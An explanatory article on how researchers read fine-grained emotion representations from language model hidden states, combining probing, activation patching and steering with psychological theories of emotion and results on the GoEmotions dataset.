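# Fine-grained interpretation of affective states in language models

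## How emotion can be read from inside a language model

Fine-grained interpretation of affective states in language models is the study of how these models represent emotions internally and how finely those representations distinguish them. An affective state is an emotion, a mood or some other feeling-like condition. A language model can name the emotion in a paragraph and write a convincing letter of condolence, but researchers cannot tell from its words how guilt differs from sadness in its internal computation. They therefore examine the numbers the model computes as it processes text. They take their categories from psychology and their tools from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what neural networks compute.

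An example from *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) shows why a model's answers are not enough. The paper tested seven open models on comments from GoEmotions, a dataset of English Reddit comments that human annotators sorted into 27 emotions plus neutral. The annotators labeled one comment, "Btw–I love your flair!", as love. When asked to identify the emotion, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the smallest of the seven models, answered "Positive Emotional State."

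Iyer and colleagues list three possible causes. The model may have detected love in the comment but given a broader label. It may have failed to put its interpretation into a word from the requested vocabulary. This happens often, and the answers that the study's scoring could not match included sensible emotion words from outside the list as well as answers in the wrong format. Or the model may have represented the comment only as something positive, without distinguishing love from joy.

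All of these explanations would produce the same three words. Asking again with a list of permitted labels helps a little. If the model then picks love, that supports the vocabulary explanation, but choosing a label is also easier than producing one, and the model could have guessed. The explanations predict different results inside the model. If the model internally marked the comment as love, its numbers for that comment should resemble those for other love comments more than those for joy comments, whatever word it produced, whereas a coarse representation should not show this difference. Iyer and colleagues ran comparisons of this kind on 36,308 comments and found that a broad split between positive and negative was most prominent, with finer distinctions still recoverable.

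### The text, the character and the next words

The phrase "the model's representation of sadness" can mean several things, and studies of emotion in language models do not all examine the same one.

Emotion can mean what a reader would say a text expresses, or what the model attributes to a character, who may be a person in a story, the user, or the AI assistant. The two often agree, but they differ when a character hides a feeling. For example, if a man says he is fine and closes the door very slowly, he is probably not calm, even though his words are.

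The operative emotion shapes what the model writes next. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, define it as the emotion concept most relevant to the text that the model is processing or about to write. An emotion concept is the general idea of a particular emotion, regardless of who has it or how it shows. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, where they work. In one of their prompts, a user who has just taken some Tylenol feels great, has no more pain and wants help to get more. The researchers varied only the dose. An internal signal for terror was stronger in the later layers at 8,000 mg, a dangerous amount, than at 1,000 mg, and the difference peaked just before the assistant's reply. The terror fits the situation and the worried reply that the model is about to write, even though the user's words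 are cheerful and the user presumably is too.

A result about one of these does not carry over to another. Iyer and colleagues say they study emotion in text, not any emotion of the models themselves. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) had models infer a person's emotion from 6,800 short descriptions of events, whose writers had reported what they felt. The prompt also made the name of that emotion the next word. The emotion a model attributes to the writer is then also the content of its upcoming answer, so a signal that tracks one will track the other.

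### Hidden states and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 16 of them in Llama-3.2-1B. Each layer performs two operations on every list and adds the results to it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network works on one token's list at a time. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state, also called a residual stream activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the process as a running sum:

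hidden state after a layer = hidden state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Llama-3.2-1B produces 170 hidden states for a ten-token comment, counting the starting lists as a layer, and a researcher has to decide which to read. Tak and colleagues mostly read the last token, because the model predicts the next word from there. Iyer and colleagues also read the final position, after a prompt that asks for the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion vectors by averaging over the tokens of whole stories. For conversations, they often read the colon after the word "Assistant", which is the last token before the reply.

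Real hidden states hold hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the average hidden state is (4, 5) over many texts about guilt and (1, 1) over many texts about sadness. Subtracting the sadness average from the guilt average gives (3, 4), a direction that points from sadness towards guilt. An emotion vector is a direction like this that researchers associate with one emotion concept.

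Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way. It is calculated by multiplying their matching entries, adding the products, and dividing by the lengths of both arrows. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. If the guilt direction is (3, 4), a new text with the hidden state (4, 3) has a similarity of (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96, while a text at (4, −3) has a similarity of zero. The length of the hidden state doesn't affect the result, so (8, 6) also scores 0.96. Researchers who want to keep the strength of the signal use the projection instead, which divides only by the length of the guilt direction. It gives 4.8 for (4, 3), zero for (4, −3) and 9.6 for (8, 6).

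The two averages, (4, 5) and (1, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so comparing only the averages would make guilt and sadness look almost identical, even though the direction (3, 4) separates them. Real hidden states can also fall within a narrow range of directions, so studies often subtract a common average before comparing them. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the mean over 171 emotion words.

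The arithmetic assumes that a concept corresponds to a straight direction, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues judge it a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Many concepts have workable directions, but researchers have also found representations that curve or spread over several interacting parts of the space. Even when a direction works, the model may also represent the concept in other ways.

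### What a probe can show

A probe is a simple classifier or projection that reads a property from hidden states. In the toy example, the guilt average projects to 6.4 and the sadness average to 1.4, so one could set a cut-off halfway, at 3.9. The text at 4.8 then counts as guilt and the text at zero as sadness. In practice, a learning algorithm finds the directions and cut-offs from labelled examples, and researchers test the probe on examples not used in training. With many emotions, each has its own direction, and the probe labels the text with the emotion that scores highest.

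Tak and colleagues trained such probes on each layer of ten models. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy rose until layer 10 of 16 and gained little after that, which suggests that the emotion information is largely present by then. *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains the reasoning behind such a conclusion using an imagined probe on the first hidden layer of a translation model. If the probe learns to tell English input from French with few errors, the layer's activations must correlate with the input language, because otherwise the error would stay high.

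The probe has established only a correlation. Texts about guilt contain more apologies than texts about sadness, so a probe that has in effect learned to detect apologies could score well on both. Even if a probe has found guilt itself, later layers may not use that information. Researchers knew this well before they turned to emotions. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) examined the gap between what a representation encodes and what a model relies on, when many studies treated probe accuracy as evidence of reliance. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review, found that people interpreted good accuracy in several ways, some better justified than others. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the distinction between available information and causal use "well-established" and adds that hidden states contain much that never shows in a model's next-word predictions.

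A failed probe is also weak evidence, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe misses. Clustering groups hidden states by similarity, without using labels, and shows which distinctions dominate their overall arrangement. A distinction can be easy to recover with a probe yet have little influence on the clusters. Iyer and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who claims a model "represents" an emotion specify whether the information is decodable, visible in the geometry, or causally used.

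### What an intervention can show

A probe shows that information is present in a model. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers intervene by changing it and observing the output.

Activation patching replaces part of the hidden state in one run with the matching part from another. In the toy example, one would overwrite the sad text's state, (4, −3), with the guilty text's state, (4, 3), let the remaining layers run, and check whether the answer changes to guilt. Tak and colleagues did this with pairs of event descriptions that had different labels, replacing activations at the last token across windows of five layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, patching the early layers had no effect, but from about layer 10 the answer usually changed to match the source text. An effect near the end of the stack is expected, because the hidden state there holds nearly everything that determines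 the next word. It is more informative that the effect begins so early, and that it begins where the probe's accuracy levels off.

Researchers can also measure how far patching moves the output. Suppose a model gives "guilt" a probability of 0.10 on the sad text and 0.80 on the guilty one, and patching raises the 0.10 to 0.66. The patch has recovered (0.66 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 80%, of the difference. Barez and colleagues warn that this ratio becomes erratic when the two original runs barely differ, which is a risk with closely related emotions.

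Patching a whole hidden state transfers everything in it, including differences between the two texts other than emotion, so it shows where the relevant information is better than it shows what that information is. The study also kept only descriptions where the model's answer matched the writer's own label, at least 2,700 per model, so its results describe only how the models reach correct answers.

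Steering is more selective. It adds a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs, or subtracts it:

new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × vector

Adding the guilt direction once to the sad text's hidden state gives (4, −3) + (3, 4) = (7, 1). The projection rises from zero to 5, past the probe's cut-off. An experiment is needed to show whether the model now writes about guilt. Sofroniew and colleagues state the strength of the added vector as a fraction of a hidden state's typical length, so a strength of 0.1 means a vector one tenth that long. In a well-known case outside emotion, researchers subtracted the average hidden state for requests that a model accepts from the average for requests that it refuses. They could strongly raise or lower refusals with the resulting vector.

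Steering supports a causal claim, but Barez and colleagues describe its limits. A vector may fail on other models or other kinds of text. It may alter several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Adding a vector also shows only that later layers respond to the added vector. Subtracting it where it was already active comes closer to testing whether the model was relying on it.

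Specificity is the hardest requirement to meet for fine-grained emotion. Barez and colleagues define it as the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total size of the effects on that behaviour and a set of controls. Suppose a guilt vector raises a model's score for guilt by 0.30, for shame by 0.25 and for sadness by 0.25, and doesn't change its score for anger. Its specificity is 0.30 / 0.80, or about 0.38. The vector has a causal effect, but it mostly makes the output more unhappy in general. Researchers who measured only guilt would miss this and report a success.

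Sofroniew and colleagues use the term functional emotion for behaviour that is modelled on that of a human under the influence of an emotion and driven by the model's internal representation of that emotion concept. A despairing reply therefore qualifies only if the representation of despair helped to produce it, which requires an intervention to establish. An active representation that has no effect on the model's behaviour does not qualify either. The definition leaves open whether a model feels anything, and none of the methods measures subjective experience.

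## What separates one affective state from a similar one

A researcher has to know how guilt differs from similar states to judge whether a vector is specific to guilt. Suppose a woman promises to post a friend's job application, forgets, and finds the envelope in her bag after the deadline. She may feel guilty because her mistake lost her friend the chance to apply. She may feel ashamed because she now sees herself as unreliable and expects others to agree. She may regret walking past a postbox that morning without stopping, and she may be sad that her friend won't get the job. All four feelings are unpleasant, and she could have them all at once.

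Changing one fact at a time helps distinguish similar feelings. Suppose a woman forgets to post someone else's application. If she had posted it and the post office had lost it, she could still be sad but would have little to feel guilty about. If the application were her own, she could regret forgetting it without having wronged anyone else. If nobody ever found out, she might still feel guilty, but one common source of shame would be missing. *The Self-Conscious Emotions* (2007), a handbook edited by Tracy, Robins and Tangney, links shame to other people's disapproval and to the fear of losing status in their eyes.

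Psychologists disagree about which of these facts are part of an emotion and which only accompany it. Their theories are about people, so the predictions below about a model's hidden states are inferences from the theories, not the theorists' own claims.

### Families, circles and gradients

Paul Ekman argued that people have separate emotions, which evolved to deal with recurring problems such as danger and loss. *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (Ekman, 1992) describes nine characteristics that he expected anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise to share, including a quick onset, a short duration and a universal signal such as a facial expression. Each emotion is a family of related states, so anger includes annoyance, fury, resentment and outrage. Ekman and a colleague had catalogued more than 60 angry expressions, all with lowered brows, raised upper eyelids and tightened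 lips. Ekman did not think the boundaries between families were fuzzy. He also expected each basic emotion to have its own pattern of brain activity, though he admitted he was "reaching far beyond the data."

The nearest equivalent in a language model would be a signal for each emotion family that appears with all its members and with nothing else. Texts that shaded gradually from fear into anger would count against the theory, as would a single signal of unpleasantness that accounted for both. Even clearly finding a separate signal for each family would not settle the case of the envelope, because Ekman lists sadness but treats guilt and shame only as candidates. He also warned that emotion words may not match what researchers find in faces and bodies. Since a language model learns from words, the arrangement of its hidden states is better evidence about emotion concepts than about emotions.

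Ekman once believed that a scale from pleasant to unpleasant could capture the differences among emotions. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, defends a similar view but adds a second scale for arousal. He was partly studying how ordinary people organise their ideas about emotion, which makes his theory easier to apply to a language model. He asked 36 students to sort 28 words into eight categories, such as excitement and misery, and then to arrange the categories in a circle with opposites facing each other. Ten students produced exactly the order he had predicted.

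On Russell's circle, pleasure lies at 0°, arousal at 90°, displeasure at 180° and sleepiness at 270°. If the circle has a radius of 1, the cosine of a word's angle gives its pleasantness and the sine gives its arousal. "Excited" falls at 48.6°, so its pleasantness is about 0.66 and its arousal 0.75. "Happy", at 7.8°, has a pleasantness of 0.99 and an arousal of only 0.14.

If a model represented emotions as Russell's circle does, two directions, pleasantness and agitation, would explain most of the similarity between emotions, and the emotions would form a ring in the plane they define. Close neighbours would be hard to tell apart, and "angry" and "afraid" are next to each other on Russell's circle. His 28 words include "sad" but not guilt, shame or regret. If those three are about equally unpleasant and agitated, two coordinates cannot separate them.

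A researcher could test whether valence and arousal are the whole representation by removing both directions from the hidden states and checking whether a probe can still distinguish guilt from sadness. If it can, the model represents something more. Earlier studies of emotion had often found further dimensions, each of which explained little of the variation, and Russell interpreted these as beliefs about what causes an emotion or what follows from it. He could therefore accept that a model separates guilt from sadness by who was to blame, but deny that blame is part of the emotion.

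In *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients*, Cowen and Keltner (2017) collected people's reports of what they felt while watching 2,185 short videos. They found 27 varieties of experience, and names such as "amusement" captured the reports better than valence and arousal did. But the boundaries between varieties were fuzzy, with reports running from anxiety to fear to horror to disgust without a clear break.

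This account predicts that a model will need many more than two dimensions to represent emotions, and that some texts will fall between categories. Either prediction could fail without the other. The first would be wrong if two dimensions preserved every distinction, and the second if the model kept 27 emotions in tight groups with nothing between them, even for texts that people find mixed. The videos are a poor guide to the envelope case, though, because a short clip gives viewers little reason to feel guilty about their own actions.

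### Who or what caused it

Appraisal theories centre on the beliefs that Russell set aside. According to Scherer (1997), they hold that the nature of an emotional reaction depends on how the person evaluates the event. Smith and Ellsworth (1985) asked people to recall experiences of 15 emotions and rate each situation. Six dimensions emerged from the ratings: pleasantness, anticipated effort, certainty, attention, whether oneself or another person was responsible or in control, and whether circumstances controlled the situation. Other theorists use different lists, and Ellsworth and Scherer (2003) compare four of these lists in *Appraisal Processes in Emotion*.

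Pleasantness mattered most across all 15 emotions but did little to separate one unpleasant emotion from another. The most useful way to tell unpleasant emotions apart was by who or what had caused the event. Guilt and shame were associated with events caused by oneself, anger with those caused by another person, and sadness with those caused by circumstances.

Those participants had started from an emotion word, which might have prompted them to supply a stereotype. Ellsworth and Smith (1988), in *From Appraisal to Emotion*, therefore reversed the procedure. They asked 240 Stanford students to recall an unpleasant experience that fitted a particular appraisal, such as feeling responsible for what was happening, without mentioning any emotion. The students wrote about wrecked cars, break-ups and the deaths of friends, and then rated how well 25 emotion words described their feelings, from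 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). These are the average ratings for four of the ten groups, each with 24 or 25 students:

| What the student recalled feeling | Guilt | Anger | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was responsible" | 5.82 | 4.63 | 5.96 |
| "I was in control" | 4.17 | 4.39 | 5.13 |
| "Someone else was responsible" | 3.38 | 5.76 | 5.28 |
| "It was beyond anyone's control" | 3.04 | 4.96 | 6.91 |

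Guilt was highest among students who felt responsible, but even they reported slightly more sadness than guilt, so a high level of sadness does not rule out guilt. Guilt stands out because it falls sharply when students do not feel responsible.

The result for sadness is less secure. Sadness was highest when events were beyond anyone's control, but those situations were also more unpleasant, tended to be more important and involved greater obstacles. The difference in sadness was no longer significant once Ellsworth and Smith adjusted for the other appraisals. They also did not find the emotional differences they had predicted for certainty and attention.

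A person can be responsible for a situation without being able to control it. Ellsworth and Smith give the example of a driver who forgets to set the brakes on a San Francisco hill, and so is responsible for a situation that soon no one can control. The woman with the envelope is in a similar position once the deadline has passed. In the table, guilt is clearly higher on responsibility than on control, even though the students' ratings of the two were closely related.

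If a model represents emotions through appraisals, changing who caused an event should affect how strongly it represents guilt much more than how strongly it represents unpleasantness. Tak and colleagues searched for directions in language models that correspond to these appraisals. It would count against the theory if a model reliably separated guilt from sadness but represented responsibility identically in both, or if changing its representation of responsibility did not change the emotion it inferred.

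The appraisals that separate guilt from sadness are much less useful for separating guilt from shame. Guilt and shame had highly similar patterns in the 1985 study, and in 1988 Ellsworth and Smith combined the words "guilty" and "ashamed" into one guilt scale. Regret was not among their 25 words. Distinguishing guilt, shame and regret also requires knowing what the feeling is about. Guilt is usually about an act and the harm it did, while shame is about the kind of person one is or appears to be. Regret is about a better choice one could have made instead. These distinctions are rough, and people don't always follow them when they use the words.

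### Constructed emotion and emotional granularity

The theories so far are attempts to find something that instances of an emotion have in common. Under the theory of constructed emotion, which the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett set out in 2017, they don't need to share a fixed core. She argues that the brain constructs each instance by using concepts learned from experience and culture to make sense of bodily sensations and the surroundings. Guilt about a forgotten envelope and guilt about outliving a friend may have little in common except that both fall under the concept of guilt.

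Barrett's view suggests that a model's representation of guilt should vary with the situation, and perhaps with the language of the text. Researchers might instead find a single direction that identifies guilt equally well in letters and novels, in several languages, and in situations unlike those they used to derive it. That would be weak evidence against her view, because people can share a stable concept of guilt even if their experiences of guilt vary widely, and a language model learns from text in which people have already applied the concept.

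Concepts also affect how precisely people describe what they feel. Emotional granularity is how finely a person or system distinguishes similar emotions. To measure it, psychologists usually ask people to rate several emotions repeatedly over days or weeks, then check whether the ratings for similar emotions rise and fall together.

Suppose one person rates guilt, sadness and anger at 6, 6 and 6 on Monday, 2, 2 and 2 on Tuesday, and 4, 4 and 4 on Wednesday. That person is using three words to report one thing, how bad the day was. Another person gives 6, 2 and 2, then 2, 6 and 2, then 2, 2 and 6, so we can tell which bad feeling was strongest each day. The intraclass correlation, a common summary of such ratings, measures how closely they agree across occasions. It is 1 for the first person, who has low granularity, and below zero for the second, who has high granularity.

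The first person may know what "guilt" means, so a vocabulary test would miss the difference. But the measure can mislead too, because someone whose bad days bring equal amounts of guilt and sadness will get a low score for reporting them accurately. Researchers could calculate the same statistic from a model's internal readings for guilt and sadness across many texts, but they would face the same problem unless they included texts in which only one of the two is present.

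### What a fine-grained account has to specify

None of these theories covers every difference between the woman's feelings. The list below combines them and adds items for problems that arise when the evidence is text. A "reading" in the table is the output of a probe or a projection.

| What to specify | In the envelope case | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from near neighbours | Guilt, as opposed to shame, regret or sadness | Match new texts for unpleasantness, arousal and wording, and see whether the guilt reading separates guilt from each neighbour |
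| Appraisals | She caused the loss | Change only who caused it, and see whether the readings for responsibility and guilt follow |
| Object | The forgotten errand | Keep the person and the emotion, change what the emotion is about, and see whether a reading tracks the change |
| Holder | The woman, not her friend | Swap their roles, and see whether the guilt moves to the other person |
| Intensity and mixture | Strong guilt with some relief | Increase the harm in steps and check that the reading rises; add a second emotion and check that both remain readable |
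| Duration | Guilt that fades once her friend forgives her | Follow the reading through later passages that contain no emotion words |
| Felt against expressed | She says cheerfully that it doesn't matter | Compare texts in which a feeling is felt and shown, felt and hidden, faked, or absent |
| Effect on behaviour | She offers to phone the employer | Strengthen and weaken the guilt representation, and compare the effects with those of equally large changes to shame and sadness |

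The question of who has a feeling rarely comes up in the psychological studies, because participants mostly report their own. A story about the envelope contains at least two people and perhaps a narrator, so a reading for guilt is incomplete unless it identifies who feels guilty.

People usually feel more than one emotion at a time. Most of Ellsworth and Smith's students reported two or more at once, and sadness and fear often occurred together. It is less clear how to treat a mixture of pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Barrett and Russell (1998), in *Independence and Bipolarity in the Structure of Current Affect*, examine whether positive and negative feelings are opposite ends of one scale or vary independently. They argue that the two views can be reconciled by accounting for arousal, measurement error and questionnaire wording. Whether a probe uses one scale or two affects what it can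 find. Suppose the friend would have moved abroad for the job, and the woman is relieved that her friend is staying. A single valence scale could cancel the relief against the guilt and give a neutral result, whereas separate positive and negative scales could show both.

Duration is difficult to measure even in people. Ekman thought that emotions usually last for seconds and moods for hours or days. When participants reported feeling an emotion for 15 or 20 minutes, video recordings showed several separate expressions of it, and he concluded that they had merged short episodes into one. Other psychologists, relying on what people remembered, put the upper limit at several hours. A researcher who finds guilt in a model at the start and end of a story has a similar problem, because the model may have carried it through the middle or inferred it again from the text.

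Ekman also distinguished felt from expressed emotion. He held that a basic emotion can occur without any visible sign, either because it is too weak or the person suppresses it, and that people can fake an expression. A probe trained only on texts whose characters say what they feel could score well by detecting the expression alone.

Behaviour is the least reliable guide to which emotion is present. Ekman knew of no observational evidence that any emotion always leads to the same action, and he noted that anger, fear and disgust can each make a person approach or withdraw. Guilt might lead a woman to confess to a friend or to avoid her for a month, and she might also apologise out of politeness without feeling guilty. A test of what guilt does therefore has to hold the situation constant and record the response the researcher expected and any others that become more likely.

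## How finely models separate emotions in labelled text

Researchers can test how finely a model distinguishes emotions by giving it texts that people have labelled and comparing its hidden states with the labels. Much of this work uses the GoEmotions dataset, so the results depend on how its labels were made and how well people could apply them.

### The GoEmotions labels

For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) collected 58,009 English Reddit comments of 3 to 30 tokens each. Three raters judged each comment, and two more joined if the first three had no label in common. The 82 raters were native English speakers from India. They saw only the comment, without its author or the discussion it came from. They could choose several emotions, and were told to choose "neutral" if they weren't sure that any emotion was expressed. A neutral label can therefore mean that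 a comment is unemotional or that its emotion is hard to identify.

Demszky and colleagues started from Ekman's basic emotions and the categories Cowen and Keltner had found with their videos. After two pilot rounds, they removed five categories, including boredom and calmness, because raters seldom chose them or seldom agreed on them. They added six others, including remorse, relief and disappointment.

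The final list of 27 emotions is much finer than Ekman's six, but guilt, shame and regret aren't separate categories. The instructions defined remorse as "regret or guilty feeling" and included shame under embarrassment. A study that uses these labels can approximate the difference between guilt and sadness by comparing remorse with sadness, but it can't compare guilt with regret.

The dataset also groups its labels more coarsely, into Ekman's six families plus neutral and into four sentiments (positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral). The sadness family contains sadness, grief, disappointment, embarrassment and remorse, so a model could score perfectly on the Ekman grouping without distinguishing remorse from sadness.

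Raters agreed much more on some emotions than on others. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.75 for gratitude and 0.56 for love, but 0.36 for remorse, 0.34 for sadness, 0.22 for embarrassment, 0.14 for nervousness and 0.10 for grief. Gratitude is easy to spot because people say "thanks". Only two words, "died" and "rip", were strongly associated with grief. Demszky and colleagues suggest that readers may need more context to recognise such emotions.

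The ratings also had a coarse structure. Ratings for fear and nervousness tended to rise together, as did those for anger and annoyance. When the researchers grouped emotions by the similarity of their ratings, the largest groups closely matched positive and negative sentiment. The rating screen may have encouraged this, because it showed the emotions in a table arranged by sentiment. Finer distinctions were also reproducible. A test for patterns that different raters shared found 27 statistically significant dimensions, as many as there were emotions, though some of the distinctions could be very small.

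To see how well a machine could learn the labels, the researchers trained BERT, an earlier and smaller language model, on the comments. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of comments given a label that deserved it) with recall (the share of comments deserving the label that received it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

BERT's macro F1 was 0.46. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all categories, so grief counts as much as admiration, which is 30 times more frequent. BERT's F1 was 0.86 on gratitude, 0.66 on remorse (precision 0.53, recall 0.88), 0.35 on nervousness and zero on grief. It tended to confuse rare emotions with more common ones of similar sentiment and intensity, such as grief with sadness. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) also gives the classifier's micro F1, which weights common labels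 more heavily, as 0.51.

BERT's macro F1 rose to 0.64 with the labels grouped into the seven families and to 0.69 with the four sentiments. Broad groups of emotions are thus easier to tell apart than the emotions within them, both in human ratings and in the output of a classifier trained on those ratings, so the same pattern in a newer model is not unusual.

### Answers and probes

Iyer and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with about 1 to 9 billion parameters each. They used the 36,308 comments with exactly one label from the 43,410 in the GoEmotions training set. Of these, 12,823 were labelled neutral and only 39 were labelled grief.

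This imbalance makes accuracy misleading. A program that always answered "neutral" would be right for 35% of the comments. The six larger models were right for only 20.6 to 26.5% when given the list of 28 labels. But the program's macro F1 would be about 0.02, because it would score zero on all 27 emotions. The table compares macro F1 for the models' answers, for linear probes trained on their hidden states, and for BERT.

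| Method | 28 labels | 7 families | 4 sentiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the model's own words (seven models) | 0.089–0.201 | not tested | not tested |
| Answer chosen from a list (six larger models) | 0.208–0.289 | 0.329–0.366 | 0.351–0.433 |
| Linear probe on hidden states (seven models) | 0.360–0.404 | 0.514–0.556 | 0.623–0.654 |
| BERT trained on the comments | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

When the models answered in their own words, the scoring program failed to match 19% to 49% of the answers to any label. Showing the models the list of labels helped the six larger ones but lowered the score of the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, from 0.089 to 0.055.

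Models scored higher when asked for coarser labels, but much of the improvement comes from easier marking. Calling a sad comment "grief" is an error with 28 labels but not with four, because sadness and grief are both negative. To check whether the models represent emotion coarsely, Iyer and colleagues converted each model's answer from the list of 28 to a sentiment, so that "grief" became "negative". For five of the six larger models, the converted answers scored at least as well as answers to a direct question about sentiment. Gemma-2-2B scored 0.488 after conversion and 0.410 when asked directly.

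The probes scored higher than the answers in every model. Each probe was trained on 70% of the comments, so it learned how these raters used the labels, including whether they tended to call a compliment admiration or love. A model that sees only a prompt doesn't have access to these conventions. The difference in scores therefore reflects both the raters' conventions and information that was present in the model but missing from its answers.

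The probes may also have relied heavily on individual words, such as "sorry" to identify remorse. Demszky and colleagues also trained a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of neural network, directly on the comments, and it scored 0.41. The comparison is rough, because that test included comments with several labels. Even so, a score of 0.36 to 0.40 doesn't require a deep understanding of emotion.

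The average also doesn't show which distinctions the probes could make. Each probe classified comments using all 28 labels, and Iyer and colleagues point out that they did not separately test close pairs such as fear and nervousness. The test set contained 15% of the comments, including about six examples of grief, which determined one twenty-eighth of the score.

### How a readable label can fail to form a cluster

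Because clustering follows the largest differences between hidden states, it can miss a distinction that a probe reads easily.

Suppose each text has a hidden state of two numbers. The first varies widely with the intensity of the feeling. The second is always 2 for remorse and 0 for sadness.

| Label | Mild | Moderate | Strong | Very strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remorse | (0, 2) | (4, 2) | (8, 2) | (12, 2) |
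| Sadness | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (8, 0) | (12, 0) |

A probe that reads only the second number, with a cut-off at 1, identifies every text correctly. KMeans, the clustering method that Iyer and colleagues used, places a chosen number of centres, k, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. When k is 2, the tightest split of the same eight texts puts the four weaker texts in one cluster and the four stronger texts in the other, so each cluster contains two texts about remorse and two about sadness.

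The silhouette measures how well separated the clusters are. For each text, let a be its average distance from the others in its own cluster and b its average distance from the texts in the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

A value near 1 means a text lies much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and a negative value means another cluster is closer. For the text at (0, 2), a is 3.49 and b is 10.10, so its silhouette is 0.65. The average over all eight texts is 0.54. If we group the texts by their emotion labels instead, the average falls to −0.13, even though the probe separates those labels perfectly.

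The silhouette doesn't use the labels, so a second measure is needed to compare clusters with emotions. Mutual information is the amount that knowing a text's cluster tells us about its label. Some would appear by luck even in random clusters, and adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for this:

AMI = (mutual information − amount expected by chance) / (maximum − amount expected by chance)

AMI is 1 when clusters and labels match exactly and about 0 when they match no better than chance. In the example, a text is equally likely to be labelled remorse or sadness whichever cluster it is in, so the mutual information is zero and AMI falls slightly below zero.

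### What the clusters followed

Iyer and colleagues clustered models' hidden states at the end of a prompt that asked for the emotion in one word. With 28 clusters, each model's best layer reached an adjusted mutual information (AMI) between 0.171 and 0.213, well above chance (0) but far from a perfect match with the labels (1). The best layers were between 76% and 94% of the way through the model. Larger models did not consistently do better.

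The researchers then tried every number of clusters from 2 to 35. The silhouette score was highest at two clusters in all seven models, and the two clusters largely followed valence. To measure this, they matched one cluster to positive comments and the other to negative ones, then averaged the shares of positive and negative comments that fell in the expected cluster. This average, the balanced accuracy, ranged from 0.783 to 0.837, where chance is 0.5. Neutral and ambiguous comments divided less neatly between the clusters.

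Finer sets of labels needed more clusters to reach 95% of their own best AMI: 13 to 17 for the 28 labels, 3 to 6 for the seven families and 2 to 4 for the four sentiments. This is weaker evidence of coarse representation than it seems, because a finer set of labels will usually need more clusters, and 13 to 17 clusters for 28 labels is about the same proportion as 2 for 4 or 3 to 4 for 7. The best AMI was also low, so reaching 95% of it did not mean recovering most of the labels.

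The mistakes within the clusters are more informative about similar emotions. With 28 clusters, two comments shared a cluster 14 to 18% of the time if they had the same label, 5 to 6% if they had different labels from the same family, and about 3% if their labels came from different families. In every model, fear and nervousness were among the three most strongly mixed of the 378 pairs of labels, embarrassment and remorse were among the top seven, and grief and sadness were among the top eleven. Embarrassment and remorse are the dataset's nearest equivalents to shame and guilt, which Smith and Ellsworth had also found hard to separate by people's appraisals.

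Rare labels make the rankings of individual pairs uncertain, and the results also depend on the clustering method. When Iyer and colleagues switched to a method that builds clusters by merging the most similar ones, labels from the same family were still mixed more often than other labels in some models, but the effect was much less consistent in other models.

The method of reading the hidden states also had a large effect. In Llama-3.2-1B, AMI was 0.171 with the emotion prompt and the final position, but 0.106 when the model read the comment without the prompt. Averaging the hidden states over the comment's tokens, with the prompt still in place, reduced it to 0.045. At the final position the model is about to name an emotion, so the clusters may partly reflect its upcoming answer. They are weaker evidence of how the model represents a comment without an emotion prompt.

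A third measurement shows that the representation has more than one or two dimensions. Iyer and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each label, which gave 28 points called centroids, and found the perpendicular directions along which these points were spread. Effective rank summarises how many directions matter. If p is a direction's share of the total spread, then:

effective rank = exp(−sum of p × ln p)

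The effective rank is 2 when two directions each have half the spread, and about 1.4 when one has 90% and the other 10%. The largest possible value for 28 centroids is 27, and the models had values of roughly 8 to 12. Two coordinates for valence and arousal would give at most 2. Part of the excess may be noise, since an average over 39 grief comments is unreliable and random errors add spread in extra directions.

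### Distances between pairs of emotions

Scoring each pair of emotions separately comes closer to answering the question about guilt and sadness. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) trained a classifier for every pair of usable GoEmotions labels, with equal numbers of comments from each label. They treated the classifier's accuracy on new comments as the distance between the two emotions. An accuracy of 50% means the emotions overlap completely, and 100% means they are fully separable.

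In Gemma-2-9B, the average accuracy was above 90% at every layer. In Mistral-7B, it ranged from about 55% to 89%. These accuracies are far higher than those of the 28-way probes, but the tasks were easier in two ways. The classifiers chose between two labels instead of 28, and they used only comments that the model had already labelled correctly, which were about 19.4% of those given to Gemma and 13.7% of those given to Mistral.

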